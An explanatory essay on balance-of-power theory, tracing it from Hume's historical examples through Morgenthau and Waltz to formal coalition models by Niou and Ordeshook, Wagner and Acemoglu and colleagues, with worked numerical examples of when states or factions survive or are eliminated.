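# Balance of power as a source of stability among states and other agents

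## What is a balance of power, and what would make it stable?

The balance of power is an idea about how states, or other agents that hold arms or resources, can coexist without a ruler above them. Roughly, each is safe as long as none grows strong enough to overpower the rest, and when one comes close, the others have a reason to combine against it. Rulers in Renaissance Italy followed such policies, European diplomats wrote the principle into the Treaty of Utrecht in 1713, and since the 1950s political scientists have tried to turn it into a theory precise enough to test.

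Suppose three states, A, B and C, hold 45, 30 and 25 units of military resources, and the stronger side in a fight always wins, loses nothing, and takes everything the loser had. *Basic elements of a model and definitions of stability* (Niou, Ordeshook and Rose, 2010) starts from nearly the same rule, that any player can overcome a weaker adversary. Now A threatens C. If C fights alone, it loses, and A then has 70 units to B's 30 and can defeat B too. But B and C together have 55 units, which is enough to stop A. B has a reason to help even if it doesn't like C or care about peace, because A could use C's resources against B.

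In the third century BC, King Hiero of Syracuse, in Sicily, was an ally of Rome, but he sent help to Rome's rival Carthage when its mercenaries rebelled. The Greek historian Polybius explained that it was in Hiero's interest for Carthage to survive, because without it nothing would restrain Rome. David Hume, in his essay *Of the Balance of Power* (1752), calls Hiero the only prince in Roman history who seems to have understood the balance of power.

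A can also offer B 20 of C's 25 units and keep 5 for itself. If B accepts, C is eliminated and A and B hold 50 units each, so neither can overcome the other.

Political scientists call the situation of these three states anarchy, meaning that no authority can enforce agreements among them. Anarchy in this sense can be orderly. An actor is anything that holds power and makes choices, usually a state, but sometimes a faction or an artificial agent. Balancing means opposing the strongest or most threatening actor, either externally through alliances or internally through one's own effort. B balances against A when it allies with C or builds up its own army. If B instead joins A, for a share of the spoils or in the hope that A will spare it, B is bandwagoning. If a fourth state were as worried as B, B might do nothing and leave that state to save C, which is called buck-passing. Polarity is the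 number of leading powers in a system, which can be one (unipolar), two (bipolar) or more (multipolar). Parity means that rivals have roughly equal power, and preponderance means that one has a large advantage.

### Four uses of one phrase

Writers use "balance of power" for at least four things:

- an even distribution of power, like a pair of scales hanging level;
- whatever distribution exists at the moment, even or not;
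- a policy of stopping any one state from dominating the others;
- a tendency of the whole system, in which balances form and form again after something upsets them.

A writer can use "balance of power" to mean the existing distribution of power and still benefit from the approval readers attach to equilibrium. Ernst Haas (1953), in *The Balance of Power*, opens with a *New York Times* sentence from March 1952 that accused the Soviet Union of trying to upset the established balance in Europe. "Balance" there meant the existing arrangement, and the accusation would make sense even if that arrangement were unequal. Haas also reports Raymond Garthoff's count of 250 uses of such expressions in Soviet writing. In 136 of them the phrase meant the general "relation of forces", especially in the class struggle, and in 87 it meant a general distribution of power. Only 17 meant an equilibrium, while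 10 meant nearly the opposite, preponderance or hegemony.

Some of this is ordinary looseness, but people also shift easily from using the phrase to describe to using it to recommend. Campbell and Burns, in the encyclopedia article *Balance of Power*, consider this mixing of the two the phrase's most important obscurity, and they think the phrase has been more useful in polemic than in analysis. Once "balance" sounds like how the world should be, anyone can claim to be restoring it. The French writer Louis de Bonald, one of Haas's examples, used the doctrine to justify Napoleon's conquests and then, in 1815, to ask for a lenient peace for France.

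### Four outcomes that "stability" may mean

To call a balance "stable" only moves the trouble to another word. One reader will think of peace, meaning no war among the actors. Others will have in mind the survival of every member, or the persistence of the present distribution, or the absence of a hegemon (a single actor able to impose its will on all the rest). The three-state example can separate them:

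| What happens to A (45), B (30) and C (25) | Peace? | All survive? | Same distribution? | No hegemon? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A attacks C, B joins C, and the two push A back to its old border | no | yes | yes | yes |
| A and B divide C without a shot and end with 50 each | yes | no | no | yes |
| B's economy grows until B matches A, and nobody fights | yes | yes | no | yes |
| C surrenders to A without a fight, and B, facing 70 units, obeys A from then on | yes | no | no | no |

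Peace holds in three of the rows, including the one where a single state ends up in charge. It fails in the first row, where balancing works exactly as its defenders describe.

Formal modellers call two of these outcomes system stability and resource stability. A system has system stability if no actor can be eliminated against its will, and resource stability if no actor or coalition can change the present distribution of resources. Resource stability is the stricter condition, because an actor that cannot lose any resources cannot be eliminated. Neither is the same as peace. Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, distinguishes system stability from peace. In each type of system he models, he finds at least one distribution of power that produces both, and the more stable of these peaceful distributions are unequal. So one cannot assume that parity is the way to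 get both peace and survival.

The partitions of Poland are the standard historical case in which these outcomes did not occur together. By 1772 Russia's victories over the Ottoman Empire had alarmed Austria, and war between Russia and Austria was possible. Frederick II of Prussia pressed for a settlement in which Russia, Austria and Prussia would each annex part of Poland–Lithuania, a large but weak state that lay between them, so that none of the three would gain too much on the others. The three annexed nearly a third of its territory. Russia and Prussia took more in 1793, and in 1795 all three divided what was left. Poland did not become independent again until 1918.

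Judged by relations among the three great powers, the partitions of Poland were a success. The powers did not go to war with one another over Poland, and none of them became a hegemon. They followed a balance-of-power policy by matching each annexation with compensating ones. That policy also destroyed Poland, with a good deal of violence, since Russia fought the Poles in 1792 and Russia and Prussia both fought them in 1794. The political scientist George Quester, quoted by Niou and colleagues, described the principle behind the European balance as a tendency of uninvolved powers to intervene on the losing side, so that no growing giant could absorb the loser. Britain and France were the obvious candidates to intervene in 1772, but neither did so when Poland's neighbours had divided the gains to keep any single power from growing alone.

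### From Hume's maxim to Waltz's theory

Hume wrote to refute the view that the balance of power was a modern invention, using mostly Greek examples. While Thebes and Sparta fought for supremacy, Athens supported Thebes until it won a great victory at Leuctra, then immediately switched to Sparta. The Athenians said they did this out of generosity, but Hume attributes it to jealousy of the winners. The successors of Alexander the Great combined against Antigonus, the strongest of them, beat him at Ipsus, and so kept their kingdoms separate for generations. Hume doubts that all of this was calculated, since Greek cities may have acted from rivalry and envy, as when the Athenians exiled citizens who had become too prominent. But he thinks the motive made no difference, because "the effects were alike" and every prevailing power met a confederacy, often one that included its former friends.

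Hume acknowledges that Rome is an exception, since no general coalition ever formed against the Romans as they subdued their neighbours one after another. Philip V of Macedon stayed neutral while Hannibal fought Rome in Italy, then joined Hannibal after his victories, on terms that Hume thinks absurd. Rhodes and the Achaean league helped Rome against Philip and later against Antiochus. Massinissa, the Numidian king whose alliance with Carthage could have kept Rome out of Africa, assisted Rome instead. Hume concludes that the principle is common sense, but that rulers, including those of his own century, often lack the sense to follow it. For him, the balance of power is a maxim of prudence that states can neglect, losing their independence as a result.

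Hume cares about independence, and he acknowledges that pursuing it can lead to war. He thinks the wars Britain led against French dominance began justly but went on far too long. The terms of the peace of 1697 had been on offer since 1692, and those of 1748 could have been had in 1743. Britain opposed France so reliably that its allies "always reckon upon our force as upon their own" and turned down reasonable settlements. Hume blames British imprudence for more than half of the country's wars with France and for all of its public debt. In general terms, his complaint is that a state that always comes to the rescue of the weaker side makes that side less willing to compromise.

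Two centuries later Hans Morgenthau, a German-born American scholar, made the balance a central concept of *Politics Among Nations* (1948). The book was for decades the leading textbook of realism, the school that explains international politics by the pursuit of power and security. Little (2014), in *Hans J. Morgenthau's Politics Among Nations*, quotes his description of the balance as "a necessary outgrowth of power politics". Morgenthau goes further than Hume by calling it necessary. He holds that when several states strive for power, some to keep the existing order and others to overturn it, their striving brings about both a balance and policies meant to preserve it. He did not think the result comfortable, because nobody can measure power exactly and a prudent state therefore wants a margin of safety, which leaves its rival with a deficit.

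Kenneth Waltz tried to get the same conclusion from much less. John Mearsheimer, in *Reckless States and Realism*, an essay on Waltz's theory, reduces it to two assumptions: states are the key actors and live under anarchy, and their primary motive is to survive. The argument of Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) then runs roughly like this:

1. With no authority above them, states must each look after their own safety.
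2. Any state may use force, so a large gain in power by one is a possible danger to the others, whatever it intends.
3. The stronger side is the greater danger. States that are free to choose therefore tend to join the weaker side, and those without useful allies build up their own strength.
4. States that neglect this suffer for it, and the rest learn from their example or copy the more successful.
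5. So balances form, and form again after a war or a collapse has upset them.

None of these steps requires anyone to want a balance. Waltz compares the process to a market, in which firms that each seek profit drive prices down although no firm intends it. Even if every state seeks superiority, the result can be a rough balance, because states resist each other's attempts. This theory generalizes Hume's remark about motives and concerns the fourth use of the phrase, the tendency of a system. It predicts that no state will dominate the system for long, but not that there will be peace, since wars are one way that balances form again, or that every state will survive.

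The argument depends most on its third step, which is also the easiest to attack. B may not rescue C, even though B would be safer if somebody did. B may leave the rescue to another state, take A's bribe, or misjudge which side is stronger, as Philip arguably did. Mearsheimer, himself a realist, concludes that Waltz's theory is better at explaining how the world should work than how it has worked. Waltz's partial answer was that he was explaining outcomes across a whole system, not the foreign policy of any particular state, so a single ruler who fails to balance doesn't refute him. But a hegemony that lasts for centuries, as Rome's did, has to count against a theory on which balances recur. How often states have combined against the strongest is a question for the historical record.

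Hegemonic-stability and power-transition theorists deny that balance is the natural condition. According to an overview on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, they instead see dominant powers emerging repeatedly. Power-transition theorists argue that one state's preponderance of power keeps the peace, because weaker states see no point in challenging it, and that the danger of war rises as a challenger's power approaches that of the dominant state.

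### Equilibrium in a game and balance in a system

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on one another, is a way to check whether the conclusion of a complicated argument like Waltz's follows from its premises. A game specifies the players, what each can do, and what each gets for every combination of choices. A strategy is a player's full plan of action. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

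A coalition is a group of actors that pool their resources, and it is a winning coalition if it can defeat everyone outside it. If three states have 45, 30 and 25 units of resources, any two of them form a winning coalition and none can win alone. Cooperative game theory assumes that coalition members can make binding agreements, but under anarchy nobody enforces agreements. Wagner thinks William Riker's *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), an early attempt to treat the balance of power in this way, went wrong by assuming that agreements are binding. His own model is noncooperative, so an agreement lasts only as long as the actors have an interest in keeping it.

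Wagner warns against confusing equilibrium with balance. He asks whether a game can have an equilibrium in which the international system it represents is unstable, and a small example shows that it can. In it, A and B each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to attack C or defend it. If both attack, they divide C so that each ends with 50 units. If at least one defends, C survives and everyone keeps what they had.

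| | B attacks C | B defends C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A attacks C | A 50, B 50, C gone | A 45, B 30, C 25 |
| A defends C | A 45, B 30, C 25 | A 45, B 30, C 25 |

Both states defending is a Nash equilibrium, because a state that switches to attack on its own gains nothing. All three states then survive. Both attacking is also a Nash equilibrium, and it leaves only two states. If anything, this second equilibrium is more stable, because a state that switches to defence on its own loses its share of C, whereas a state that abandons mutual defence on its own loses nothing.

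An even distribution of power can also be unstable. Suppose two states hold 50 units of power each, and whichever strikes first wins. It is not a Nash equilibrium for both to wait, because each state gains by striking while the other waits.

In the game over C, C itself has no moves, but a real C could offer B, or even A, some of its resources in return for protection. C would also benefit from distrust between its attackers, because during the division either one could seize more than its agreed share, pass 50 units, and turn on the other. Wagner considers allies' inability to hold one another to a fair division one of the important protections for a threatened state.

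## Can shifting coalitions protect every member of a group?

William Riker's theory of coalitions implies that a group of actors under anarchy should keep shrinking. If any coalition with more than half of the system's resources can take everything from the rest, some coalition always has a reason to do it. After it destroys the minority, the winners can split and start again among themselves.

Game theorists describe the difficulty in terms of the core, the set of divisions that no coalition can overturn to the benefit of all its members. Suppose any two of three actors can seize all 100 units, and the actors hold a, b and c. A and B can both gain by seizing everything unless a + b is already 100, and the same is true of the other two pairs. A stable division would therefore need a + b, a + c and b + c to equal 100 each. Adding these conditions gives 2(a + b + c) = 300, but a + b + c is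 only 100, so the core is empty. For example, if A and B take 50 each, C can offer B 60 and keep 40. A, now left with nothing, can then offer C 50, and the cycle continues.

An empty core means that no division of resources is stable, but this instability need not eliminate any member. In parliaments, majorities form and dissolve all the time, and the losers can join a later majority. A state that has lost all its resources doesn't come back, so a single change of coalition can eliminate it permanently. This makes Riker's prediction worse for states than for legislators, but it also gives each member of a winning coalition reason to fear that a later coalition will eliminate it.

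### Fear of being the next victim

Niou and Ordeshook (1986) start from that worry in *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*. In their model, leaders want more resources but put their countries' survival first, and they consider the games that would follow before entering a war or an alliance.

In the earlier example, states A, B and C have 45, 30 and 25 units. Suppose A proposes that it and B divide C, and offers B 10 of C's units. A would then have 60 units to B's 40, and would eliminate B next. B should therefore refuse, even though it would gain 10 units. B can safely accept only a division that leaves A with no more than 50 units, which means B must get at least 20 of C's.

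C can work this out too, and can offer A 5 of its units in return for being left alone. A would then have 50, the most it could have reached through its deal with B, because B would never help it past 50. C would keep 20 units instead of none.

### Essential actors

The general model needs only a few definitions. Each actor i has resources r_i, and R is the total. A coalition wins if it holds more than R/2. Fighting costs nothing, captured resources keep their full value, and everyone knows everyone else's holdings. Stated a little loosely, the moves are these:

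- A threat is a winning coalition together with a new distribution in which all its members gain at the expense of somebody outside it.
- A counterthreat is a different winning coalition and distribution, proposed by a threatened actor, which that actor and its new partners prefer to what the threat would give them.
- A counterthreat is viable if no later threat can undo it and eliminate the actor that made it.

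By the first theorem, which concerns survival, a system is system stable exactly when every actor is essential. An actor is essential if it belongs to at least one winning coalition that would stop winning if any member left. An essential actor has something to offer others, because some group of them wins with it and loses without it. It can also offer one of its partners a total of exactly R/2, and no rival can safely offer more. Any coalition that wins with an inessential actor would also win without it, so the others have no reason to make concessions for its support.

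Suppose five actors hold 120, 50, 50, 40 and 40 units, 300 in total, so a coalition needs more than 150 to win. The others threaten one of the actors with 40. They need the largest actor to succeed, since the other three attackers hold only 140 together. The victim therefore cedes 30 units to the largest actor, which then holds exactly 150, and survives with 10. The largest actor has no better option, because any partner that helped it past 150 would be left defenseless against it.

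Now suppose that four actors hold 100, 90, 80 and 10. The total is 280, so a winning coalition needs more than 140. Any two of the three larger actors have enough, and no coalition needs the fourth. If the fourth actor gives its 10 units to the largest, the largest reaches only 110, and the other two, with 170 between them, could still have taken those units. So the fourth actor is inessential, and the others can eliminate it. The remaining three are all essential, so elimination stops there.

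An actor's survival depends on whether its units would make up a shortfall in someone's coalition, not on its size alone. In the first example, an actor with 10 units out of 300 survives, while in the second, an actor with 10 out of 280 is doomed.

Under the second theorem, a system is resource stable, meaning that its distribution of resources persists, only when one actor holds exactly half the total (R/2). No coalition can then win without that actor, which will join only if it gains. Any gain would give it more than half and leave its partners helpless, so nobody invites it. If the largest actor has less than half, some coalition can threaten another actor, which must give up resources to survive. Van Belle (1998), in *Balance of Power and System Stability*, calls a resource-stable system frozen.

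| Distribution | More than this wins | Essential actors | What can happen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100, 100, 100 | 150 | all | all survive, but one may have to cede up to 50 |
| 120, 50, 50, 40, 40 | 150 | all | all survive, but resources can change hands |
| 150, 50, 50, 40, 10 | 150 | all | all survive and the distribution is frozen |
| 100, 90, 80, 10 | 140 | the first three | the others can eliminate the fourth |
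| 160, 80, 60 | 150 | the first only | the first can eliminate everyone else |

The top row is awkward for anyone who thinks of a balance as a level pair of scales. Three equal actors all survive, but any of them may have to pay for it. The distribution that nobody can change has one actor as large as all the others put together, just short of being able to dominate them. (With only two actors the two ideas coincide, since each then holds half.)

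In the five-actor example, a payment replaces a war and brings a kind of peace, though the victim loses three quarters of its resources. Neither theorem guarantees that threatened actors will always find the right payment before fighting starts.

In *System stability and the balance of power* (1989), a chapter of the book that set out the theory in full, Niou, Ordeshook and Rose conclude that both kinds of stability are possible. Shale Horowitz goes further in *The Balance of Power* (2001). He finds that if every threatened country must be able to act as a crucial partner in deterring any threat, all members of minimum winning coalitions keep everything they have. If there only has to be some coalition available to deter each threat, even countries outside those coalitions keep everything. In the four-actor example, that would save the actor with 10 units and spare the actor with 40 from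 giving up 30.

The difference depends on whether the other actors will protect a victim they don't need. Under Niou and Ordeshook's assumptions, the actor with 80 units has no reason to protect the actor with 10, because it would still be essential if the two larger actors split those 10 units evenly and grew to 105 and 95. Horowitz's weaker condition comes close to assuming that somebody will help anyway. He attributes this condition to the traditional literature, where it is indeed common, but it doesn't explain who would help, and no state stepped in to prevent the partition of Poland in 1772.

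### Wagner's game of attack and betrayal

In Niou and Ordeshook's 1986 model, actors propose coalitions and distributions, but the model doesn't represent the fighting step by step. Wagner's model from the same year represents it as an extensive-form game, a tree of moves in which each state sees what the others have already chosen before it chooses.

Suppose A and B attack C. C can direct its forces against one of them, say B, and A then absorbs C's resources without opposition. If A keeps going, it will hold more than half of the total resources, and B will be unable to resist it. Before that happens, B has to stop attacking C and turn against A, and C will gladly join it. A knows this, so it has a reason to stop short. C survives because its two attackers can't trust each other to stop at an agreed point.

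How much C keeps depends on how quickly an unopposed attacker can absorb resources relative to how long states need to redirect their forces. Wagner admits that this particular formula is somewhat artificial and cares more about the general point. He suggests that the American–Soviet conflict over the division of Germany is perhaps an example of it.

Several findings follow. Systems with any number of actors from two to five can be stable when the total of resources is fixed, in the sense that all the actors survive. Conflict of interest promotes this stability, because partners whose gains come at each other's expense have more reason to watch each other. Contrary to much of the older literature, three is in one well-defined sense the most stable number. Niou and Ordeshook's test gives one way to see why three might be special. If nobody holds more than half, then every actor in a three-actor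 system is essential, whatever the exact numbers. With four actors that guarantee disappears, as the actor with 10 units found out. (Whether it matters how many great powers there are in the real world is a larger debate, with other considerations in it.)

Wagner's more stable peaceful distributions are unequal, which fits well with the frozen distributions in the table. Inequality is linked to stability in two models with different rules, so the result is harder to dismiss as an accident of one set of definitions. But both models use a fixed threshold at half, which accounts for most of the result.

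Wagner's most surprising finding is that a greater ability to make binding agreements may reduce stability. States under anarchy are usually thought to suffer because nobody enforces their promises. But if A and B could sign an enforceable treaty to divide C and stop at 50 units each, neither would have to guard against the other, and C would be eliminated. Wagner therefore objects to the binding agreements in Riker's theory, but not to its assumption that one side's gain is another's loss or to its lack of repeated play.

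A binding treaty among all three states never to attack one another would save C, so the result counts only against enforcement that is available to conspirators but not to everyone. The result also explains why Wagner thinks research on the Prisoner's Dilemma is irrelevant to his game. Two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma would both do better if they could trust each other, so more cooperation is good for everyone in the game, whereas in Wagner's game trust between two players endangers a third.

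### Can a victim buy its way out?

Robert Powell and Emerson Niou independently pointed out to Wagner that C, the victim in his example, could lose less by giving A just enough to bring it to half the total before A took more by force. With holdings of 45, 30 and 25, this is the transfer of 5 units described earlier. In Niou and Ordeshook's theory, threatened actors normally survive by making such transfers, but Wagner's rules don't allow voluntary transfers.

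Wagner replies that transfers would change his result only if B could not answer them. If B learns of the offer in time, it can make C a better one, and both B and C would rather combine against A than let A profit from C's weakness. Niou and Ordeshook's payment therefore works if it is complete before B can react, but Wagner's reasoning holds for any payment slow enough to let B make a counter-offer first.

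So the disagreement is about timing. C survives in both models, but they differ on how much it loses and whether another actor ends up with half. Which model is more realistic presumably depends on what is being transferred. A province takes time to hand over, and everyone can see it happening, while money or a fleet can move faster.

### Stability without anyone to enforce it

The 1986 model borrowed its reasoning from cooperative game theory, which Wagner blamed for Riker's error, so a reader could still ask who enforces its coalitions. *Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook 1990) rebuilds the model as a noncooperative game in extensive form with no outside enforcement.

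Niou and Ordeshook ask when the balance of power and collective security would each ensure the sovereignty of all states. Under collective security, all members combine against any aggressor, whomever it attacks. They conclude that there is "at least one world", though an abstract one, in which anarchy produces stability. The working-paper version, *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (1990), compares this world to the frictionless planes of introductory physics. *Alliances in Anarchic International Systems* (1994) uses the same kind of game as a basis for predicting which alliances will form.

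This is a useful existence proof. It refutes the claim that anarchy must end in the destruction of the weak, since one consistent counterexample is enough, but it doesn't show how common such worlds are. In *Summary and conclusions*, the last chapter of the book's online edition, Niou, Ordeshook and Rose (2010) acknowledge that they deliberately looked for the circumstances in which stability emerges. They also think their historical work gives the idea an empirical foundation. But someone who deliberately looked for circumstances in which stability fails would also have found plenty, and the place to look for them is in the assumptions.

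### Loosening the assumptions

The first assumption is that war uses up no resources. If it does use them up, weak actors can be safer from attack, but others also have less reason to rescue them. If the actors with 120 and 50 units would lose 45 units between them by conquering an actor that has only 40, they will leave it alone. But suppose that A, with 45 units, demands 4 from C. A would then have 49, B would still be safe, and B won't go to war over 4 units. If C would lose 6 units by fighting, it hands over the 4. B has to act, almost regardless of its losses, only when A's next demand would take A past 50. In this example, the losses from war barely change anyone's chances of survival, but resources shift towards the strong.

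The problem is worse if some states dislike war so much that they won't fight even at that point, and Horowitz lists conflict-averse preferences among the things that can make the mechanism fail. In their book, Ordeshook, Niou and Rose include war costs and geography, and find a fundamental conflict between the concepts of "balancers" and "central powers". They also add economic growth, which can push an actor past the one-half threshold without any war. Niou and Ordeshook had treated growth and preventive war in a two-period model in 1987.

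The assumption that the larger side always wins matters even more, because it makes half of the resources a sharp threshold. If 150 units always lose to 151 and never beat 150, an actor with exactly half cannot defeat the others combined. If the odds instead follow each side's share of resources, that actor has an even chance against everyone else combined, and a ruler who likes gambling might take it. Horowitz names this combination of uncertainty and a taste for risk too.

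Uncertain outcomes also weaken an actor's fear of being attacked next. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of the resources in the fight. A and B attack C, divide the spoils in proportion to their strength, and then fight each other. They beat C with a probability of 75 per cent. B then has 40 units against A's 60 and wins with a probability of 40 per cent. Its chance of ending up with all 100 units is 0.75 × 0.40, or 30 per cent, so on average B ends with the 30 units it started with. An actor that cares about average gains no longer has a reason to refuse, but one that puts survival first would still refuse, since it would be giving up a safe 30 units for a 70 per cent chance of destruction.

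Polborn and Polborn (2025), in *Power Consolidation*, analyse a game of this type for three members of an authoritarian regime, who share the spoils of office according to their power. One agent can start a conflict alone, or two can do so together, chance helps decide the outcome, and the losers are out. Coalitions of two can form in their model although both members foresee that they will turn on each other after they win. In other words, Niou and Ordeshook's leaders are right about what happens next, but knowing it doesn't always stop them. (The calculation changes again if the victims' power vanishes instead of passing to the winners.)

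The third assumption is that resources move from one actor to another without loss. The actor with 40 units saved itself by making the largest actor exactly as strong as all the others combined. Suppose that half of what it hands over is lost because factories stop working or the people in a ceded province resist. It must then give up all 40 units to create the same balance. The largest actor gains 20 and reaches 140, the three bystanders together also have 140, and the actor that gave up its resources has nothing left. Many sources of power, such as a defensible coastline or a skilled population, are even harder to transfer than this.

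Whether the smallest actor is safe also depends on what a theory assumes about bystanders. With holdings of 50, 30 and 20, Niou and Ordeshook's theory treats the distribution as frozen, because only a coalition with more than half can take anything. *Pillage and property* (Jordan 2006) lets any coalition rob any less powerful one, costlessly and with certainty, so if the actor with 50 stays out, the actor with 30 can take all 20 units from the smallest. With holdings of 50, 25 and 25, neither smaller actor could rob the other, since they are equal. The largest couldn't recruit one against the other either, because it would want a gain, and any gain would take it past half.

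Jordan describes the outcome with a stable set of distributions. No distribution in the set can be overturned in favour of another in the set, and every distribution outside it can be overturned in favour of one inside. He interprets such a set as a balance of power that arises within the game, and proves that it contains only finitely many distributions. This is much weaker protection than a rule under which any distribution is stable if one actor holds half. *Asymmetric majority pillage games* relaxes Jordan's assumption that agents differ in what they contribute to a coalition's power only through their wealth. With three agents and a linear rule for power, only special cases have stable distributions that leave everyone with something.

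Niou and Ordeshook's theory also requires actors to know the distribution of power precisely. Suppose the largest of the five actors has 125 units, but the victim believes it has 120. The victim cedes 30, as the theory recommends, and creates an actor with 155 units that can destroy everyone, including the victim. A cautious victim would cede a little less, but then the distribution isn't frozen and somebody can threaten the victim again. Morgenthau's complaint that nobody can measure power exactly is especially damaging to the theory, because the victim has to hit a precise number.

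Even actors who know all the numbers still have to find partners. Zhang, Li and Mei (2025), in *Power Allocation Games on Signed Networks*, model countries that divide a fixed amount of power between attacking enemies and supporting friends or themselves. A country is safe if its own effort plus its friends' support exceeds the attacks on it, precarious if the two are equal, and in danger if the attacks are greater. Each country's first priority is to stay out of danger. It then wants as many friends as possible to be out of danger and as many enemies as possible to be precarious or in danger. Zhang, Li and Mei prove that the game always has a Nash equilibrium in which no country is in danger.

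Suppose three mutual enemies have powers of 8, 6 and 4, numbers that appear in an example in *Countries' Survival in Networked International Environments* (2017), a study of an earlier version of this game. The strongest country can commit 5 units against the second and 3 against the third, while the second and third commit 1 unit against each other. If each attack meets an equal one in return, all three countries have used all their power and are not at peace, but they survive in a precarious state.

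Zhang and his co-authors tested the game on data from the Second World War, where a measure of survival likelihood based on it predicted countries' safety with an annual accuracy above 70 per cent. This is limited evidence about balancing, because the model takes each country's friends and enemies as given, and a theory of balancing has to explain how countries become friends or enemies.

The same three countries can also reach an equilibrium in which only one survives. *Countries' Survival in Networked International Environments* proves that such an equilibrium exists whenever all countries are enemies and each is weaker than its enemies combined. In this example, the strongest country sends 4 units against each of the other two, which use all their power against each other. The second country then faces attacks of 8 with its 6 units, the third faces attacks of 10 with its 4, and nobody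 attacks the first. Neither victim can save itself by changing its own plan, because all its power already counts towards its defence.

All three countries in this example are essential, since any two of them have more than half of the 18 units and none has more than half alone. Niou and Ordeshook would correctly say that each victim has a counterthreat. If the second and third countries both turned on the first, they would have 10 units against its 8, and neither would still be in danger. But a Nash equilibrium only rules out gains that a country could make by changing course alone, and here the two countries would have to stop fighting each other and turn on the first together.

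## When will the winners of a coalition turn on one another?

If the countries with powers of 6 and 4 unite and destroy the one with 8, the country with 4 then has to fear its partner.

In *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006) build a theory on the fear that the winners will turn on one another. They have juntas and committees in mind, but the actors could be states. Each actor has a fixed amount of power, and any group with more than half of the remaining power can eliminate everyone else. An eliminated actor never returns and its power disappears, whereas in Niou and Ordeshook's theory the victors keep it. When the eliminations stop, the survivors divide a fixed prize in proportion to their power, and nobody can make a binding promise to divide it differently. Each actor therefore wants first to survive, and then for the other survivors to have as little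 power as possible.

### Finding the group that survives

A coalition is self-enforcing if no winning subgroup could expel the rest and then remain intact itself. The definition refers to itself, but subgroups are always smaller than the group, so one can work upwards from the bottom:

1. A single actor is self-enforcing.
2. For any larger group, list the subgroups that hold more than half of its power. If one of them is self-enforcing, the larger group is not. If none is, the larger group is.
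3. Among the self-enforcing groups that hold more than half of the whole system's power, the one with the least total power ends up ruling.

The last step works because any two majorities have members in common. Those members get a bigger share of the prize in the less powerful majority, and neither majority can win without them.

A pair is self-enforcing only if its members are exactly equal, because otherwise the stronger can expel the weaker. If actors A, B and C have powers of 3, 4 and 5, any two could remove the third. But if B and C removed A, C would then remove B, so B refuses. A refuses to join either B or C for the same reason. No actor has a majority alone, so all three survive and take 3/12, 4/12 and 5/12 of the prize.

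If an actor with a power of 6 joins actors with powers of 3, 4 and 5, the total is 18, and a coalition needs more than 9. Every group of three has enough power and is self-enforcing, because no member outweighs the other two combined. The weakest such group is 3, 4 and 5, with a total of 12. These three remove the strongest actor and then hold together.

| Powers | More than this wins | Who remains | Who goes |
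| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3, 4, 5 | 6 | all three | nobody |
| 3, 4, 5, 6 | 9 | 3, 4, 5 | 6 |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | 11 | 3, 4, 5 | 10 |
| 2, 4, 7, 10 | 11.5 | 4, 7, 10 | 2 |
| 2, 10, 15, 20, 21 | 34 | 2, 20, 21 | 10, 15 |
| 2, 10, 15, 20, 40 | 43.5 | 10, 15, 20 | 2, 40 |

The strongest actor has a strength of 10 in both the third and fourth rows. In the third row, it is stronger than any two of the others combined, so none of them will risk being left in a trio with it, and it is eliminated. In the fourth, the actors with 4 and 7 are together stronger than it, so the weakest actor is eliminated instead.

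The last two rows differ only in the power of the strongest actor. It survives with 21 units and takes almost half of the prize, but with 40 it is too dangerous a partner, and the others remove it. The actor with 40 units would therefore gain by destroying 19 of them, if the others could see the destruction and it could not rebuild them. Acemoglu and colleagues make the same point about people who might give up their guns to be acceptable to a coalition.

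### Why three, seven and fifteen

Suppose the actors are so nearly equal in power that a larger group is always stronger than a smaller one. A single actor is self-enforcing, but a pair is not. A group of three is self-enforcing because a majority needs at least two members, and no pair lasts. Groups of four, five and six are not, because each contains a trio that has a majority and would hold together. A group of seven is self-enforcing because a majority needs at least four members, and no group of four, five or six is self-enforcing.

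Each safe size is twice the previous one plus one, because that is the smallest size at which the previous safe group is too small to be a majority. This gives 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and so on, matching the formula 2^k − 1 that Acemoglu and colleagues prove. A group of fourteen near-equals would lose seven members at once, while a group of fifteen would lose none.

When actors differ in power, the possible sizes of a self-enforcing group are much less restricted. Under majority rule, a group of any size except two can be self-enforcing if power is distributed in the right way. But adding or removing one member always makes a self-enforcing group stop being self-enforcing. If a member is added, the newcomer alone and the old group are both self-enforcing, and whichever is stronger can expel the other. If a member is removed, the remaining group can't be self-enforcing, because adding that member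 back would then produce a group that isn't self-enforcing, and the original group was.

A newcomer can displace an existing member. If an actor with 2 units of power joins actors with 3, 4 and 5, a coalition needs more than 7 of the 14 units for a majority. The weakest self-enforcing majority is then the actors with 2, 3 and 4, so the actor with 5 is excluded. If no one joins and the actor with 3 dies, the actor with 5 removes the actor with 4. If a newcomer is weak enough, the others exclude it and nothing else changes. Small changes in the members' power don't usually change who rules. So the theory's stable groups can tolerate slightly wrong estimates of power much better than the arrival or collapse of a member.

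### When partners can trust each other

In this theory, a group is safe because its members could not rely on one another in a smaller group. Anything that makes a smaller group more reliable can therefore endanger the larger one. Acemoglu and colleagues show this by letting some actors merge permanently into a party before the game starts. With powers of 3, 4 and 5, the weaker two form a party, remove the strongest, and share the whole prize. Wagner's warning about enforceable treaties between conspirators also applies here, although his model has different rules.

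A stricter voting rule can do the same damage, even though it looks like protection for minorities. Suppose that eliminating anyone takes more than 58 per cent of the power present. The actors with 3 and 4 have 58.3 per cent of the total of 12, so they can still remove the actor with 5. The actor with 4 would then have only 57.1 per cent of the remaining 7, too little to remove its partner. The actor with 3 can therefore safely join the attack on the actor with 5, so the trio is no longer stable. Presumably the same arithmetic would apply to armed states if attackers needed a margin of superiority to win.

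All of this requires actors to think several moves ahead, and people don't reliably do that. In an experiment at the University of Hawaii, 132 undergraduates played a version of the game in groups of three, with powers of 20, 35 and 45, usually for a $5 prize. The theory predicts that all three players will always share the prize. They did so in about 30 per cent of early games and 40 per cent of later ones, and at least half of the first few games ended with one player holding everything. Players with a power of 20 accepted about half of the offers to form a pair. When they successfully proposed a pair with the player who had a power of 35, that player ended up taking the whole prize 79 per cent of the time.

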